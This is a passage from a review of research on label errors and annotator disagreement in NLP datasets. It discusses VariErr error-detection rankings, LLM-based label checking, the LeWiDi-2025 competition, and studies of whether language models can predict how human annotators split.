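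Hard-to-learn items are a natural place to look for errors, because a wrong label contradicts what the model has learned from similar items. But a model that is bad at arithmetic could also keep giving a low probability to the correct label for the item about the 48 delegates. A model could do the same with "neutral" for the boats that sank in the Pacific and the Atlantic, if most similar pairs in the data are labeled "contradiction". Low confidence shows only that a label doesn't fit the patterns the model has learned. The method can also miss errors that most annotators share, because the model will quickly learn to repeat them with high confidence.

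### Ranking the labels in VariErr

Earlier tests of error detection often used labels that researchers had changed at random, and these errors are easier to spot than real ones. VariErr allowed a more realistic test, in which Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods rank the dataset's 878 distinct first-round labels from most to least suspicious. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who chose it later stood by it, which was true of 129 labels.

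They scored the rankings by average precision, which is high when the errors are near the top. For each error, they calculated the share of errors among the labels from the top of the list down to and including that one, then averaged these shares. If the errors are in first, third and sixth place, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and average precision is 72 out of 100. A random order of VariErr's labels scores about 14.7, the overall percentage of errors.

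| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| Cartography (low confidence first) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Fewest of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest of VariErr's four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Least approval from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |
| Fewest of VariErr's annotators, with cartography breaking ties | 50.4 | not reported |

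Cartography alone was only somewhat better than chance. The test used a small model trained on VariErr's 500 items, without access to the annotators' explanations. GPT-4 rated how well each explanation supported its label, so GPT-4's advantage may come partly from this extra information. However, GPT-3.5 had the same information and did worse than cartography.

Counting how many annotators chose each label worked better than GPT-4 without using the text, partly because VariErr's strict definition rarely counts popular labels as errors. Cartography worked best when added to this count. Using it to break ties between labels raised average precision from 40.8 to 50.4, the highest score in the study.

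GPT-4's false alarms are a bigger problem than its score suggests. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors and 54 were valid. At most 11 of the valid labels were on items with only one valid label, so at least 43 were legitimate alternatives on items with several. Deleting all 100 labels would have removed those alternatives along with the errors.

### Error detection with newer models

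Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to replace the human explanations with ones written by four open models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model explained every label it could justify, then scored how well the explanations supported the labels. Average precision on VariErr ranged from 13.6 to 26.8, with the best result from Llama 3.3 70B when it scored its own explanations alongside those of the other three models.

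These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 31.3, because GPT-4 rated the annotators' explanations, while these models rated their own. In the newspaper item, the annotator who chose entailment wrote only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". A model may write a better argument for entailment, and its score would then no longer reflect that annotator's mistake. The models were also very permissive, explaining nearly all three labels for every item, while the annotators had explained 1.76 on average. After the models had scored their own explanations, most set-ups still accepted more than two labels per item.

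Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious labels improves training. They trained two small models on VariErr's first-round labels and measured how well each predicted ChaosNLI's label distributions for other items. Removing the labels a language model had rejected improved the F1 score in all 24 combinations they tried, whereas removing the labels the annotators had withdrawn lowered it. Zuo and colleagues see this as evidence that language models can help detect errors.

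The test does not fully support that conclusion. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the predicted distributions were further from ChaosNLI's than before, even though F1 had improved. ChaosNLI's hundred labels per item also include people's mistakes. If a withdrawn label reflects a common mistake, keeping it in the training data can help a model predict what people will choose.

Label errors can look like model errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) scored models' choices of dictionary senses against three versions of the official labels, each more thoroughly corrected than the last. The models' answers stayed the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 85.2% to 94.9% and Claude Fable 5's from 85.6% to 95.2%, eliminating about two-thirds of each model's apparent mistakes.

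So when a label predicted by one of these models differs from the original label in this data, the original is often at fault, and a human check is worthwhile. But the scores don't separate labels that were plainly wrong from labels that were only slightly worse choices, like one of the two overlapping senses of "paper", so they don't measure whether a model can tell errors from valid variation.

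In their work on error decomposition, Xu and colleagues start from the opposite problem, that some of a model's errors may be due to an ambiguous task. They give the same items and instructions to new annotators and compare how often the people and the model depart from the reference labels. If the people do so on a share *h* of items and the model on a share *m*, they divide the model's errors into

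$$\text{task-driven}=\frac{hm}{h+m}\qquad\qquad \text{model-specific}=\frac{m^2}{h+m}$$

They calculate this separately for labels that are one step off on a rating scale and for labels that are further off.

The formula doesn't account for whether people and the model made errors on the same items, which would be better evidence of a shared cause. Also, whenever a model improves, the formula makes its model-specific errors fall by a larger percentage than its task-driven errors. For example, if *h* is 20% and a better model lowers *m* from 30% to 10%, model-specific errors fall from 18% of items to 3.3%, while task-driven errors fall only from 12% to 6.7%. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors, while task-driven errors hardly changed. That may be true, but the formula is biased towards this result.

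### Predicting how people will split

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing, and inference (VariErr's first-round labels). Teams could predict each item's label distribution, each annotator's label, or both.

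A large language model was the overall winner in both tasks. Its team trained it on more than 40 other datasets with annotator disagreement and then on each competition dataset. They also gave it as many examples as possible of each annotator's earlier labels, which improved its predictions a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference. The three best teams predicted each annotator's labels, then added up the results to get a distribution.

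How well this worked depended on the dataset. For irony, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, hardly better than the 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. For VariErr, which had only four annotators, the best system, a much smaller model than the overall winner, got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for the same baseline. But the leading systems for VariErr used annotators' explanations, which can nearly reveal the label. VariErr's first-round labels also include those that annotators later withdrew, so a perfect score would require predicting errors as well as valid labels.

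The best predictions of the irony distributions were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Most items had only about five annotators, so even a system that predicted the true share for each item exactly would score badly. For example, if 60% of all people would call a reply ironic, the share among five randomly chosen people differs from 60% by 17 points on average. The results therefore don't show how much the predictions could still improve.

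All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can predict the views of new people.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models on data covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The models had not been trained on any annotators' labels for the task, and ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The study compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, which were built on the same base models but had learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

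Researchers got a distribution of labels from each model in two ways. They either asked it what share of annotators would choose each label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the share was better in more than 90% of comparisons, both for predicting which items would divide annotators and for matching the distribution of the annotators' labels.

On items where annotators disagreed a lot, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they did about equally well. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read some of the answers and found that those from reasoning models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while those from ordinary models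 took more account of people's different backgrounds.

These models did poorly on items with high disagreement. Ni and colleagues chose items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so answering "50%" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, each kind of model was off by 19 to 29 points on every dataset. Small models trained on thousands of human labels were usually closer. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

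Ni and colleagues also distinguish predicting disagreement from being well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies. It can correctly predict, with full confidence, that most people will call a comment toxic, even if 40% of people won't. That confidence is justified, but anyone who took it as a measure of agreement would wrongly think the comment uncontroversial.

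### Thirty answers from one model

Kamath and colleagues compared people's ratings in ProbCOPA with those of eight reasoning models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model rated the likelihood of each hypothesis 30 times. The models' typical ratings were close to people's when people found the hypothesis very likely or very unlikely. They differed more for hypotheses that people rated between these extremes, because the models rarely gave middling ratings.

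The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than the human ratings on all 210 items. On a sample of 30 items, telling the models to answer as different kinds of people had little effect, and more reasoning didn't significantly change any model's median rating. The pooled answers of all eight models came closer to the human distributions, but answers from a new group of people came much closer still.

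Kamath and colleagues also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Some models produced endless nonsense before their ratings varied as much as people's. Raising the temperature is also a crude way to reproduce human disagreement. If a model choosing between two labels gives one a probability of 90%, doubling the temperature from its normal value of 1 lowers this to 75%. The same happens for every item with that starting probability, including those on which people all agree.

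Thirty answers from a model are more like one person's repeated labels than like labels from thirty people. People differ in what they know, how they read a sentence and which standards they apply. The model's answers all come from the same training and vary only because of randomness in how it produces text. Like one person's repeated labels, they don't show how much annotators differ from each other.

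A model may give the same answer every time because it predicts people well. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, the best guess for any one person's answer is "toxic", and a model that gives its best guess will answer "toxic" all thirty times. This may be one reason why Ni and colleagues got better results by asking for the share directly. In ProbCOPA, models had to estimate how likely an event was, not predict how people would rate it. The experiment shows that the models' repeated answers can't replace those of a group of people, but it doesn't show that the models would fail to predict the group's ratings if asked.

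The length of a model's reasoning could help identify contentious items, even when its final answers hardly vary. Gemini 3 produced longer reasoning for items on which people's ratings varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. Most other models showed the same pattern more weakly.

### Is a model unsure where people disagree?

Another approach is to look at the probabilities a model gives to the possible labels. If these are nearly equal, the model is uncertain, and people may disagree too.

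In 2026, Riedler and colleagues tested this on VariNLI-VE using 13 open models that can process images and have 2 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model's uncertainty with both the annotators' disagreement and their lack of confidence. The median correlation was only 0.235 when the premise was a caption and 0.147 when it was a photograph.

The lower figure for photographs may be due more to the models' trouble interpreting images than to disagreement. Many of the models matched the majority label on about 90% of captions, but none did so on more than 62% of photographs. When most people thought a photograph contradicted the hypothesis, the best model matched them only 42% of the time. These models are fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones available in 2026.

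Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, found similar correlations with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three much older and smaller models, which they trained only on majority labels. Combining several copies of a model worked best, with average correlations of about 0.22 for emotions and 0.21 for film reviews, and lower ones for hate speech. Even models trained on the full label distributions reached only 0.29 to 0.38.

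The correlations that Alies and colleagues found are low partly because the emotion dataset had only about three annotators per item. Suppose a dataset has two labels, and people would split 90 to 10 on half the items and 60 to 40 on the other half. Three random annotators would disagree on about 27% of the items in the first half and 72% in the second. A model that correctly identified which half each item belonged to would still have a correlation of only 0.45 with the annotators' disagreement. Even a perfect model might therefore not have scored much above 0.5 on the human data that Alies and colleagues used.

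### The right split without the reason

Suppose a future model could predict the exact share of toxic labels for any comment. If 60% of a comment's labels were toxic, the model would predict 60% whether difficulty, ambiguity, subjectivity or carelessness had caused the split. It could do this without representing the cause, for example by learning only that comments with certain words tend to divide people.

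A model asked why annotators disagreed may give a plausible answer that isn't the true one. The models that Zuo and colleagues tested could produce a reason for nearly every label on every item, including labels that no annotator had chosen. Experts who guessed at the causes of disagreement in LiveNLI often failed to match the annotators' own reasons, and a model's guesses also need to be checked against annotators' reasons.

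Models may be more useful for suggesting explanations that people can test. A model could propose two readings of a disputed sentence. Annotators could then say which readings they accept and which label goes with each, as annotators did for Liu and colleagues. Any evidence of ambiguity would come from the annotators rather than the model.
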